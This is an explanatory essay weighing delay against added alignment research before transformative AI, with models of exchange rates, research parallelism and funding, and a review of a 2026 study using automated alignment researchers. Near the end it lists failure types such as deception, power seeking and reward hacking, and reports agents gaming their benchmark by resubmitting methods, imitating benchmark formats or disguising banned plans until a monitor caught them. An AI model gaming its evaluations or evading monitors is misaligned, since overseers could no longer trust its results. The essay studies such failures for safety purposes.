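# Buying delay versus adding alignment research just before transformative AI

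## What is being compared, and over what period?

Delay and alignment research are two ways to lower the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. Delay gives alignment researchers, and everyone else, more time before the next dangerous system. Shortly before such systems arrive, people with money, staff or political influence have to decide how much of each to add.

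Suppose a developer's newest system is close to dangerous, and its next training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, is due to start. The company can delay the run by three months, or it can start on schedule and move fifty engineers and a tenth of its computing power from product work to alignment. Funders and governments face much the same choice. A funder can pay for policy work aimed at a slowdown or for research grants, and a government can restrict large training runs or finance research. Each can do some of both, but money spent on one option can't be spent on the other.

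### The terms

Transformative AI means AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by automating most research. The term describes an effect on society, and *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes large uncertainty about how much time will pass between creating such a system, deploying it and seeing the change it brings. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* adds that people use this and related terms differently, and that even one person's definition tends to be vague.

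A narrower term, the dangerous capability level, is more useful to a developer scheduling a training run. It is the point at which a misaligned or misused system could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A system might reach that level before it has changed the economy at all.

Delay means extra calendar time before any developer takes the next dangerous step in capability. It can be shorter than the pause that produces it. Suppose the developer pauses for three months, but its nearest rival would have reached the same level one month after the developer's original date. The world gets one month of delay, and the developer uses up its one-month lead over that rival.

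Delay can come from three sources:

- A single developer can hold back its own training or deployment, as OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, did with parts of their training in 2026.
- A national government can restrict development by law, which binds the developers within its reach and leaves the others free.
- Several governments can agree on limits and check that the others keep to them.

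The measures also differ in whom they slow. *Slowing AI*, a short post on the value of time just before transformative AI, gives the example of a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such a ban would stop the leaders and let others catch up, whereas more expensive computing power would slow all developers by roughly the same amount.

Research effort means what goes into alignment research in a given period. It has three inputs:

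- People choose the questions, design the experiments and judge the results.
- Computing power runs the experiments, and a developer has to take it from other training or from customers.
- AI labour is the work of AI systems that write code, run tests and propose ideas.

AI labour may grow much faster than the other two. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in October 2025, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra argued that once AI systems have almost fully automated AI research, society should redirect as much of their labour as it can to protection against later generations of AI, including alignment. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, observed that the major developers all describe something like this as their plan, but that none had committed to redirecting a specific share of AI labour.

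### When crunch time starts

Crunch time is the period just before developers deploy systems at a dangerous capability level, when near-dangerous systems already exist. *Slowing AI* treats it separately from earlier years partly because AI models are stronger by then and can speed up technical research, and because researchers can see more clearly what the dangerous systems will look like. A developer that has the actual model can also spend the extra resources needed to make it safe, which nobody can do in advance. The post concludes that, roughly speaking, time is more valuable in this period than earlier. How much more is unclear even for a single goal, and many of the differences between the periods depend on whether people realise they are in crunch time.

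*What's going on with crunch time* considers all the decisions over the years that affect how transformative AI turns out, and defines crunch time as a period when many important ones fall close together. That period could last a day or five years, and could involve one decision by one company or thousands of decisions by thousands of people. There might be several such periods, or human influence might decline slowly with no peak in important decisions. A person's confidence that crunch time has come might jump from 5% to 65% overnight or stay around 48% throughout, and perhaps only one company will know that it has come.

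Recursive self-improvement, the technical process behind most of these worries, also has no clear starting point. In this process, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Quickly, There's No Time* makes this point, but holds that it is still useful to speak of a time after which the process has clearly begun and people are increasingly uninvolved.

Late recognition is therefore a practical risk. Cotra told Wiblin that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI capability, would probably not lead anyone to sound an alarm, because evaluators write harder tests once developers' models reach top scores on the existing ones. She thinks a measured rise in the pace of discovery inside a company would be a much clearer signal, but a very late one. Her plan for redirecting AI labour needs a window of at least six months or a year, which people must notice as they approach it. The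 plan would fail if capability jumped within days or weeks.

Something close to late recognition has already happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that Anthropic had in mid-July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. But it thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it published that judgment in November, almost four months later.

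A government or funder choosing between delay and research has even less information than the developer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a fair reason for this secrecy in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, replying that publishing the details would risk giving others "a road map" for going faster.

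In the autumn of 2026, people disagreed about whether crunch time had begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration through AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, says she thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that by the end of 2027, without a deliberate slowdown, a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Others find the evidence weak. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) takes the finding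 seriously but notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) considers the redactions alongside Anthropic's coming share sale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI systems manage far shorter tasks in real research than benchmark trends imply. Progress could be fast on well-defined tasks and slow on messy ones, so both sides may be reading their own data correctly.

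### Where each lever acts

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, offers a simplified model that helps to place the two levers. Every developer in it has a capability frontier, the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Three "security factors" decide whether that succeeds:

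- Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. It widens the safety range and makes a given level of capability cheaper to reach safely. Work on an AI system's motivations counts here, and so do limits on what a system could do if it went wrong, and stronger defences in the outside world.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development brings. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, forecasts, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.
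- Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development where safety requires it. Carlsmith's examples run from caution inside one company to limits on computing power, mutual commitments that each party can verify, and enforcement by governments.

Carlsmith compares the situation to an expedition in a dark cave, parts of which are covered in slime that gives off poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight that shows where the slime is, and capability restraint is the self-control the party needs to stand still until the way is clear.

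Capability restraint produces delay, as when a developer pauses its training run. A developer that moves fifty engineers to alignment work contributes mostly to safety progress. It also contributes to risk evaluation, because alignment research includes checking whether a system does what its developers intend. Carlsmith grants that safety progress and risk evaluation overlap, since making systems safe and knowing when they are safe are closely tied.

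The overlap between research and delay can distort a comparison of their costs. Suppose ten of the fifty engineers build a better test for hidden goals in AI systems. The other engineers may use it to find what to fix, and its results may also lead the company's board to pause the run. If an analyst counts the whole cost of the test under research and the whole benefit of the pause under delay, delay will look cheaper than it is.

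When there are several developers, each has its own frontier and its own range, and one developer's caution does not make up for another's recklessness. Fear of falling behind a rival also pushes each to accept more risk. But they share some things, such as published research, common testing methods and the rules that governments enforce. A funder can therefore buy delay or add alignment research for many developers at once, for instance by paying for safety methods that all of them can use or for ways to verify an agreement between them.

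### Comparing at the margin

The model treats a system as either inside the safety range or outside it, which Carlsmith acknowledges is a simplification. Three months or fifty engineers will seldom carry a system all the way from unsafe to safe. More often they shift a probability, and for that Carlsmith separates how hard the alignment problem turns out to be, which people cannot control, from how well civilisation responds, which they partly can. The overall risk is then a sum over the possible degrees of difficulty:

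risk of failure = Σ P(difficulty) × P(failure given that difficulty)

Adding delay or research lowers the second term and leaves the first unchanged. Comparing the two options at the margin means asking how much the next unit of each would lower the sum, and what that unit would cost. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, medium or hard.

| Difficulty | Risk with no change | Risk after a three-month hold | Risk after moving fifty engineers |
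|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Medium | 40% | 34% | 36% |
| Hard | 90% | 89% | 90% |
| Average | 44.0% | 41.7% | 42.7% |

The hold lowers the risk by 2.3 percentage points and the staff transfer by 1.3. But if the hold costs three times as much, it lowers the risk by only about 0.8 points for the cost of one transfer, so the transfer is the better next step. If a second transfer of fifty engineers achieves half as much as the first, because the most promising projects already have their staff, it would lower the risk by about 0.7 points. The hold would then be the better next step, provided that the first transfer has not changed how much the hold lowers the risk. The order of purchase is therefore one transfer, then the hold, then perhaps more engineers.

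Choosing where to put the next million dollars does not require settling whether delay or alignment research matters more in total. Someone may believe that no safe outcome is possible without alignment research and still put the money into delay, if research already has most of the money it can use well. The reverse position is just as consistent.

Carlsmith advises improving the response where the expected gain is highest, and he warns against demanding safety under every conceivable version of the problem. That demand could pull research effort into "provably safe" systems and away from humbler methods that work. It could also push efforts at restraint towards coercive and centralised world governance, which would have many harms of its own. He still finds it disturbingly plausible that the problem is extremely hard, and thinks improving the odds is worthwhile even then.

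Delay has different downsides for developers and governments. A developer that delays a training run loses sales and some of its lead, and *Slowing AI* points out that a lead used up now is not available later. For governments, *Iron Makes Iron*, which an OpenAI employee wrote in a personal capacity, says policies against self-improving AI put economic growth, geopolitical competition and national security at stake, among other things. Carlsmith considers it only a "costly non-failure" to avoid loss of control but give up the main benefits of very advanced AI. Moving people and computing power to alignment work is also expensive, but a company can do it without its rivals' consent, and a funder can do it with grants.

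Months, salaries and political goodwill have no common unit, so anyone comparing delay with added alignment research needs an exchange rate between a month of delay and an amount of research. A 2022 proposal to buy time for alignment researchers depended on such a rate.

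## How much added research equals a month of delay?

### The 2022 proposal

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez advised many alignment researchers to stop doing alignment research and buy time for the rest of the field. They estimated that about 20% of alignment researchers were already buying time, and recommended raising that to 40 to 60%. Their essay, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*, appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people who work on AI risk discuss their ideas.

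They mostly had in mind work that would change what AI companies do, and said they had thought less about governments. Their examples included:

- tests that could show a developer that its new model was dangerous, and so lead it to hold the model back
- papers that demonstrate theoretical worries in real AI systems, partly to convince people at the companies
- conferences and conversations between alignment researchers and AI developers.

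The main argument for delay is that postponing AGI by a year adds a year of work by the whole field, including the few people who produce most of the progress, while a year spent on alignment research adds only one person's work. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best researchers are more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so most of the benefit of a median researcher's work on delay would come from the extra time it gives much better researchers. They told anyone with a reasonable chance of being among the best to stay in research.

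They valued late delay most, such as when a test stops a company just before it deploys a dangerous system. Their reasons were much the same as those in *Slowing AI*, but they also expected the field to be at its largest by then, and thought a year of research with AI assistants might be worth 5 to 10 years without them. A general slowdown, such as one caused by companies publishing fewer of their advances, adds time when researchers have neither these assistants nor a nearly finished system to study.

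The essay puts the exchange rate at 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research for each hour a researcher spends buying time. It describes several assumptions behind this estimate as conservative, but it doesn't include the calculation, which was still being revised. The essay is therefore weak evidence for the rate, although the multiplication does not depend on it.

### Objections and replies

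Linch, a commenter on the Forum, recalled an estimate of about 300 alignment researchers and guessed that 30,000 people were advancing AI capabilities. On those numbers, buying time looks 100 times less efficient than alignment research, so a person would have to be about 100 times better at buying time than at research to justify switching.

Another commenter, Emrik, replied that the 30,000 set the deadline for both activities, so their number cancels out. An average member of a field of 300 contributes about 0.3% of its work. To do as much good by buying time, that person needs to delay the deadline by only 0.3% of the time they spend trying, or little more than a day for a year's work. In a field of 3,000, three hours would be enough.

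Linch disputed this, because slowing development goes against the interests of the people doing it. Companies would gladly adopt a safety method that was as easy to install as a free software package, but a request to stop building AGI meets more resistance as more people have a stake in it. Emrik agreed, but added that a larger field also contains more people whom a good argument can persuade, and later became much less optimistic about buying time. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the number of alignment researchers determines how much a day of delay is worth, while the number of people with a stake in AI affects how hard it is to get one. Linch's ratio of 100 to 1 doesn't measure either of these.

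Several commenters worried that badly done efforts to delay AI would backfire. On LessWrong, habryka argued that warnings about how powerful AGI will be often make people want to help build it. Advocacy also tempts people to exaggerate, and vague concern about safety can turn into a fight over who controls AI. Max Clarke, on the Forum, thought a clumsy attempt to slow developers could make them less willing to cooperate later, whereas a failed alignment project usually changes nothing. RobertM replied that alignment research has backfired too, and cited OpenAI as an example of work that began with safety in mind but ended up advancing capabilities.

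The risk of backfire matters a great deal when the expected gain is about a day. An effort with a 60% chance of adding two days and a 40% chance of losing three adds nothing on average. Larsen and colleagues agreed that poor outreach was dangerous, and wanted outreach to be done by people with good judgment and a strong grasp of the technical arguments. They thought papers grounded in experiments carried less of this risk, because writing them mainly requires technical skill.

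The authors also conceded that slowing the most careful companies could let a less careful one get ahead. In 2022 they guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others led less careful developers by more than six months. They were willing to accept a lower chance that the winning company would use a good alignment method in return for a higher chance that somebody would find one. Larsen considered this trade-off the strongest argument against the proposal.

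Commenters also doubted that alignment researchers had the right skills for buying time. Jan Kulveit suspected that anyone whom the essay persuaded to switch would be a poor choice for the more ambitious work, and said the useful people understand both the technical problem and the strategy. Another commenter observed that the skills the essay listed for buying time, such as designing experiments and strengthening existing ideas, are those of a good machine learning researcher, whom alignment research also needs.

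The authors favored moving median researchers to buying time because they believed that results in alignment research depend more on a few exceptional people than results in buying time do. Emrik doubted this, because social influence is also concentrated in a few people. The authors allowed that the hardest ways of buying time might depend more on exceptional talent than routine alignment research does. If buying time does depend that much on exceptional people, a general recommendation that 40 to 60% of the field work on it is hard to defend. A day of delay would still be worth as much as Emrik calculated, but fewer people could bring one about.

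### A simple model

A small model makes it possible to calculate an exchange rate. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data on alignment research:

progress = A × L^λ × T

Here L is research effort, T is the time available, and A is a constant for how productive the effort is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures diminishing returns to adding effort in the same period. Doubling the effort doubles progress if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5. Returns diminish because the new researchers partly repeat what others are doing or take on less promising projects. Time has no such exponent because researchers who get another month can build on last month's results, so they have less reason to duplicate them.

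Suppose 12 months remain before a developer deploys a dangerous system. A three-month delay multiplies T, and therefore progress, by 1.25. To get the same progress without the delay, effort must be 1.25^(1/λ) times as large throughout the 12 months.

| λ | Extra effort equal to one more month | Extra effort equal to three more months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 11% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 56% |
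| 0.3 | 31% | 110% |
| 0.2 | 49% | 205% |

The percentages depend on the length of the window. If three months remain, one more month adds a third to the available time, and at λ = 0.5 it has the same effect as 78% more effort.

The percentages in the table should stay the same even if research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, so that the thirteenth month achieves less than the first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard equation from growth economics that includes this effect. In it, the rate of progress depends on L^λ and falls as knowledge accumulates. If effort is constant, total progress depends on effort and time only through the product L^λ × T. Harder ideas therefore reduce what an extra month achieves, but they reduce what extra staff achieve by just as much.

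Differences in talent do change the exchange rate if people measure effort by counting staff. To put the 2022 argument about the best researchers in numbers, suppose that in a field of 100 people, ten researchers each produce ten units of progress a year and the other ninety produce one each, for a total of 190. Three extra months add about 48 units. A funder who can hire only ordinary researchers needs 48 of them to match that, even without diminishing returns, rather than the 25 implied by the table.

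### What evidence there is for λ

Economists call the duplication of effort "stepping on toes", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses λ in this sense for AI research. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) gives the broadest evidence. It combines many earlier estimates of how the output of new knowledge responds to research inputs, which average about 0.2. The estimates were higher in studies that measured inputs by labour, and there were some signs that journals had published a skewed selection of results (publication bias).

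An average of 0.2 would make three months of delay equal to tripling research effort. But these estimates describe ordinary research and development, and alignment over a single year may behave differently. Researchers also disagree on what to measure. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys studies that count dollars or full-time researchers as inputs, and patents or economic productivity as outputs. Alignment research has no accepted measure of output.

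When the number of researchers grows and progress per researcher falls, the cause may be duplicated work or harder remaining ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that these two effects are hard to separate statistically, and uses λ = 0.75. At that value, three months of delay is equivalent to 35% more effort.

*Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) describes a reason for diminishing returns besides duplication. In its mathematical model, researchers either advance the frontier of knowledge or catch up with what others have found. A larger community moves the frontier faster, so each member spends more time catching up. This probably matters more in crunch time than in ordinary years, because fifty engineers who join an alignment team for three months could easily spend the first month reading.

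Identical AI systems doing research can also duplicate each other's work, even when they share results. *AgentRxiv* (2025) found that three automated laboratories working in parallel reached given levels of accuracy sooner than one did, but repeated some of each other's experiments. They produced three times as many papers, and the total cost rose from $92 to about $280. The experiment is too small to yield a value for λ.

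For a one-year window, values between 0.3 and 0.75 are a reasonable working range. One month of delay then equals 11% to 31% more research effort, a range wide enough to change many decisions.

### When AI labour is growing

The table assumes constant effort, but effort may grow quickly just before transformative AI because AI systems do more of the research. Suppose effort doubles every four months for a year, reaching eight times its starting level. An extra three months at that final level would add 59% to the year's total progress if λ = 1, and 40% if λ = 0.5. Without the growth, the extra three months would add 25%.

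At λ = 0.5, a developer who added research instead would need 97% more effort than planned throughout the year to make the same 40% gain.

These results assume that researchers can keep using the strongest AI systems during the delay. A developer that postpones its next training run can usually allow this. A developer that pauses because its newest model has behaved dangerously may have to withdraw that model from research as well. A delay can also give researchers more computing power, if the developer gives its alignment team what it had reserved for the training run. The next table shows how much three months would add to the year's progress in each case.

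| Research effort during the delay | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the final level, because alignment researchers get the freed computing power | 119% | 57% |
| The final level | 59% | 40% |
| Half the final level, because the developer withdraws its newest model | 30% | 28% |
| The level at the start of the year | 7% | 14% |

At λ = 1, a delay that limits researchers to the tools of a year earlier is worth about an eighth as much as one that lets them keep their best systems. Anyone planning a pause should therefore decide beforehand which models alignment researchers may keep using, with what safeguards, and who gets the computing power that the pause leaves idle. A law that stops large training runs but permits the use of existing models would do more for alignment research per month of delay than one that shuts those models down. Shutting them down may still be necessary if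 they are dangerous.

### Steps that extra staff cannot shorten

In the formula, enough extra effort can make up for any shortage of time, but this isn't true of serial research, whose steps must be done in order. For example, an alignment team may have to train a model, test it for hidden goals, change the training method based on the results, and then train and test again. More staff can run several of these sequences at once, but they can't start the second round of a sequence until the first has finished.

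Suppose a project would take the present team 12 months, including four months of serial work that more staff can't speed up. With N times as many staff, it would take 4 + 8/N months, so doubling the team would cut the time to eight months and a tenfold increase would cut it to 4.8. If the developer plans to deploy in three months, even an unlimited team would need a delay of at least one month, and any realistic team would need more.

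Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, argues that standard growth models are wrong to assume that enough researchers can produce progress at any speed (*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, 2026). No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

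Trammell identifies two limits in AI research. Some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and faster chips shorten that wait, but adding more chips doesn't. Researchers must also divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine them, so only a finite number can be useful at once. Automated researchers could greatly raise that number, since new copies start with the same knowledge and share code and records easily. Trammell expects a large one-time improvement from this but doesn't think it removes the limit.

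Nate Soares applied the distinction to alignment in *a note about differential technological development*. In his simplified example, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 900 of them divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 divisible person-years, because only 24 years remain for the 25-year pieces.

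Soares thinks that many people can share the work of observing how current AI systems behave, but that building a theory of how minds work is hard to divide. In the worst case, a theory may need a new generation of researchers who grow up with a half-finished version and see past its confusions. *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* cites his comparisons with Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry, and asks whether alignment researchers could find ways to divide theoretical work.

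Commenters replied that his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering speeds up when more people join, as it has in wartime. One defender of the post answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve, and that large numbers of engineers would become useful once somebody did. Another commenter thought that practical alignment methods, without a complete theory, might be enough for AI systems up to about human level, and that those aligned systems could then help align the next ones.

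The evidence that much of alignment research is serial is thin, consisting of historical comparisons and researchers' impressions. Trammell says that almost nobody has studied how well AI research in general can be split into parallel work. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which the agents mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could run the same test on an alignment problem, such as detecting a hidden goal planted in a model.

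Serial work strengthens the case for delay only when the delay is long enough for researchers to complete a step. Three extra months could allow one or two more rounds of training and testing, which no amount of hiring would provide. The same three months would make almost no difference to a theory that takes 25 years to develop. Someone who shares Soares's view has good reason to want a very long delay, but much less reason to value a short one.

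### Setting the rate against the price

The exchange rate does not settle the choice, because delay and research have different prices.

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on alignment research and could postpone a training run for three months. The delay is worth as much as $560 million of extra research if λ = 0.5, and as much as $1.1 billion if λ = 0.3. If the delay costs the company $2 billion in lost sales, extra research is cheaper at either value of λ. If it costs $800 million, research is cheaper only at λ = 0.5. In this invented example, the cheaper option depends on the cost of the delay as well as λ. The comparison also assumes that the developer can quickly buy 56% more research at the usual rates. It probably can't, because experienced alignment researchers are scarce and the computing power may already be assigned to another team.

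A funder usually pays for a chance of delay. If a $10 million grant for policy work has a 5% chance of causing a three-month delay, the expected delay is 0.15 months, or four to five days. In a 12-month window with λ = 0.5, that equals about 2.5% more research effort. If the whole field spends $400 million a year, 2.5% of its spending is $10 million, so the policy grant is as good as a research grant of the same size. If the field spends $2 billion a year, the policy grant is worth $50 million of research, five times what it cost.

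Emrik described the same effect for individual researchers. As a field grows, an extra dollar of research adds proportionally less to it, while a day of delay gives time to more people. But the conclusion is very sensitive to the 5%, and a funder has far less evidence for that number than for the cost of a research grant. Political resistance could make the 5% much smaller.

### Which lever gets less money?

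Diminishing returns favour the option that has received less money, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that this is delay. Plan 1 is to use international coordination to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and to build it safely later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues. The post claims that Plan 2 receives so much more funding that Plan 1 is the better investment even for people who have greater hopes for Plan 2.

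The reasoning is sound if the difference in funding is large enough. Suppose each plan's benefit grows with the logarithm of its funding, so that each doubling of a plan's funding adds as much benefit as the last, and suppose Plan 2 has 20 times as much money. The next dollar then does more good in Plan 1 if doubling Plan 1's funding would achieve more than a twentieth as much as doubling Plan 2's. Someone could therefore think Plan 1 quite unlikely to succeed and still have reason to fund it.

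But the post gives no figures, and its author was moving into Plan 1 work at the time. The total also depends on which work counts as Plan 1. The post excludes AI policy that does little to reduce extreme risks, which makes Plan 1 look small. A broader definition would include tests that could lead a company to stop, and much of the money for those comes from technical safety budgets.

Estimates of how many alignment researchers are buying time depend heavily on the definition. Larsen and colleagues put the share at 20% in 2022. A commenter on their essay thought it was already close to 50% by the essay's own definition, because safety staff at AI companies can persuade managers not to deploy a dangerous system. Both figures count people rather than money and are four years old. They suggest that campaigns for an international halt are a small part of the whole, which fits the claim in *Plan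 1 and Plan 2*, but they do not support a particular ratio.

A small budget is also a poor guide to what more money would achieve when returns start low. A $200,000 research grant can pay for a useful study by itself. A campaign for an international agreement may achieve nothing until it has enough money, expertise and contacts in several governments, and then achieve a great deal. A funder considering an underfunded campaign of this kind should ask whether the next grant would bring it to that point.

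## How much can added research achieve in a short period?

A developer can assign more people and computing power to alignment in a day, but the additions may take months to produce anything useful. That lag hardly matters if a dangerous deployment is a year away, but if it is three months away, much of the extra effort could come too late.

### What slows a late surge

New staff need training, and the people who train them have less time for research. Suppose fifty engineers join an alignment team of fifty, three months before deployment. In the first month they produce nothing and take up a fifth of the existing team's time. In the second month they work at half speed, and in the third at full speed. On these invented numbers, doubling the headcount adds 43% to the quarter's work, before accounting for diminishing returns. If deployment is only a month away, adding them reduces the team's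 output by a fifth.

Some work has to start early, no matter who does it. Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic when he wrote *The Checklist*, expected developers to do most of the necessary work before transformative AI exists. He pointed out that developing a good test for dangerous capabilities takes many iterations, so teams should start trying tests for the next level of capability while those tests still seem premature.

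Researchers also need access to the newest models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says on its *Compute Cluster* page that safety research often requires cutting-edge models, and that the cost excludes many researchers outside industry. Its free cluster has 80 A100 GPUs, chips used to train and run AI models. But free computing power does not let outsiders study models that developers have not released.

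Even a developer's own staff can lose access to its models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company found preliminary evidence on 7 August that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, and moved work on it into more secure research environments. In the following week, the number of GPUs used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Bowman thought that staying close to the frontier to keep access to such models was perhaps Anthropic's top priority in the preparatory years, which is hard to reconcile with delay.

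The computing power a surge of research requires depends on how long each experiment runs and how many chips it uses. In a 30-day month, 100 GPUs can complete 144,000 experiments that each take half an hour on one chip. If each experiment takes three days on eight chips, the same 100 GPUs can complete about 120. Researchers need the longer experiments to study failures that appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days.

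Someone then has to judge the results, and a three-month pause could be over before a developer receives an outside review. For example, Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 included a section on the dangers of automated AI research, and METR published its review of that section on 8 May. The reviewers thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. They objected to the size and framing of a survey Anthropic relied on, and noted that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

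### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

AI labour could get around some of these limits, because a developer can start hundreds of agents at once and none needs months of on-the-job training. The most detailed test comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models. The team first released the study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

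| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
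| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal and ignores what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents surveyed the published literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, stopping earlier if the scores stopped rising. Each of the five read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitoring agent approved the code for the method, a small open model trained with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scored the model, and the research agent began again with a new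 proposal.

The team measured each failure with three to five benchmarks and scored each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed. A model that went from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. The team combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. It disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. It also barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and kept one further benchmark hidden from them.

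According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted in tests with Petri, an automated tool that simulates conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour from a model. But methods that agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. The results therefore depended on people having already chosen and validated several good benchmarks for each failure.

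The comparison with human researchers covers seven of the ten failures. The team collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. The team then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

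Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct contest. The human researchers had one attempt, while the agents could revise their methods repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, though a second attempt might have changed that. The team also acknowledges that researchers at the leading companies might have produced stronger ideas with more time and resources.

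The size of the agents' advantage depends on whether they are compared with the average or the best human result. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. But Anthropic describes the agents' best method as 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

Chen and colleagues think the results support a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine them. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, whereas the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, although all of them had read the same literature, most of it presumably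 written by people.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, while others imitated the format of the benchmarks in their training data or disguised a banned plan. None of the reported results came from cheating. The authors caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a future model might.

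In a smaller experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The audit was both the agent's target and the final measure, so this near match is weaker evidence than the main study's results on hidden benchmarks.

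The team has released its code, but no independent group appears to have published a replication or a detailed criticism. Two earlier results were similar, though both also came from Anthropic or its fellows. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak with little human help. In April 2026, nine Claude agents worked on getting a weak AI model to supervise the training of a stronger one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they recovered 97% of the performance gap for about $18,000 in computing costs, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week.

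### Questions without a score

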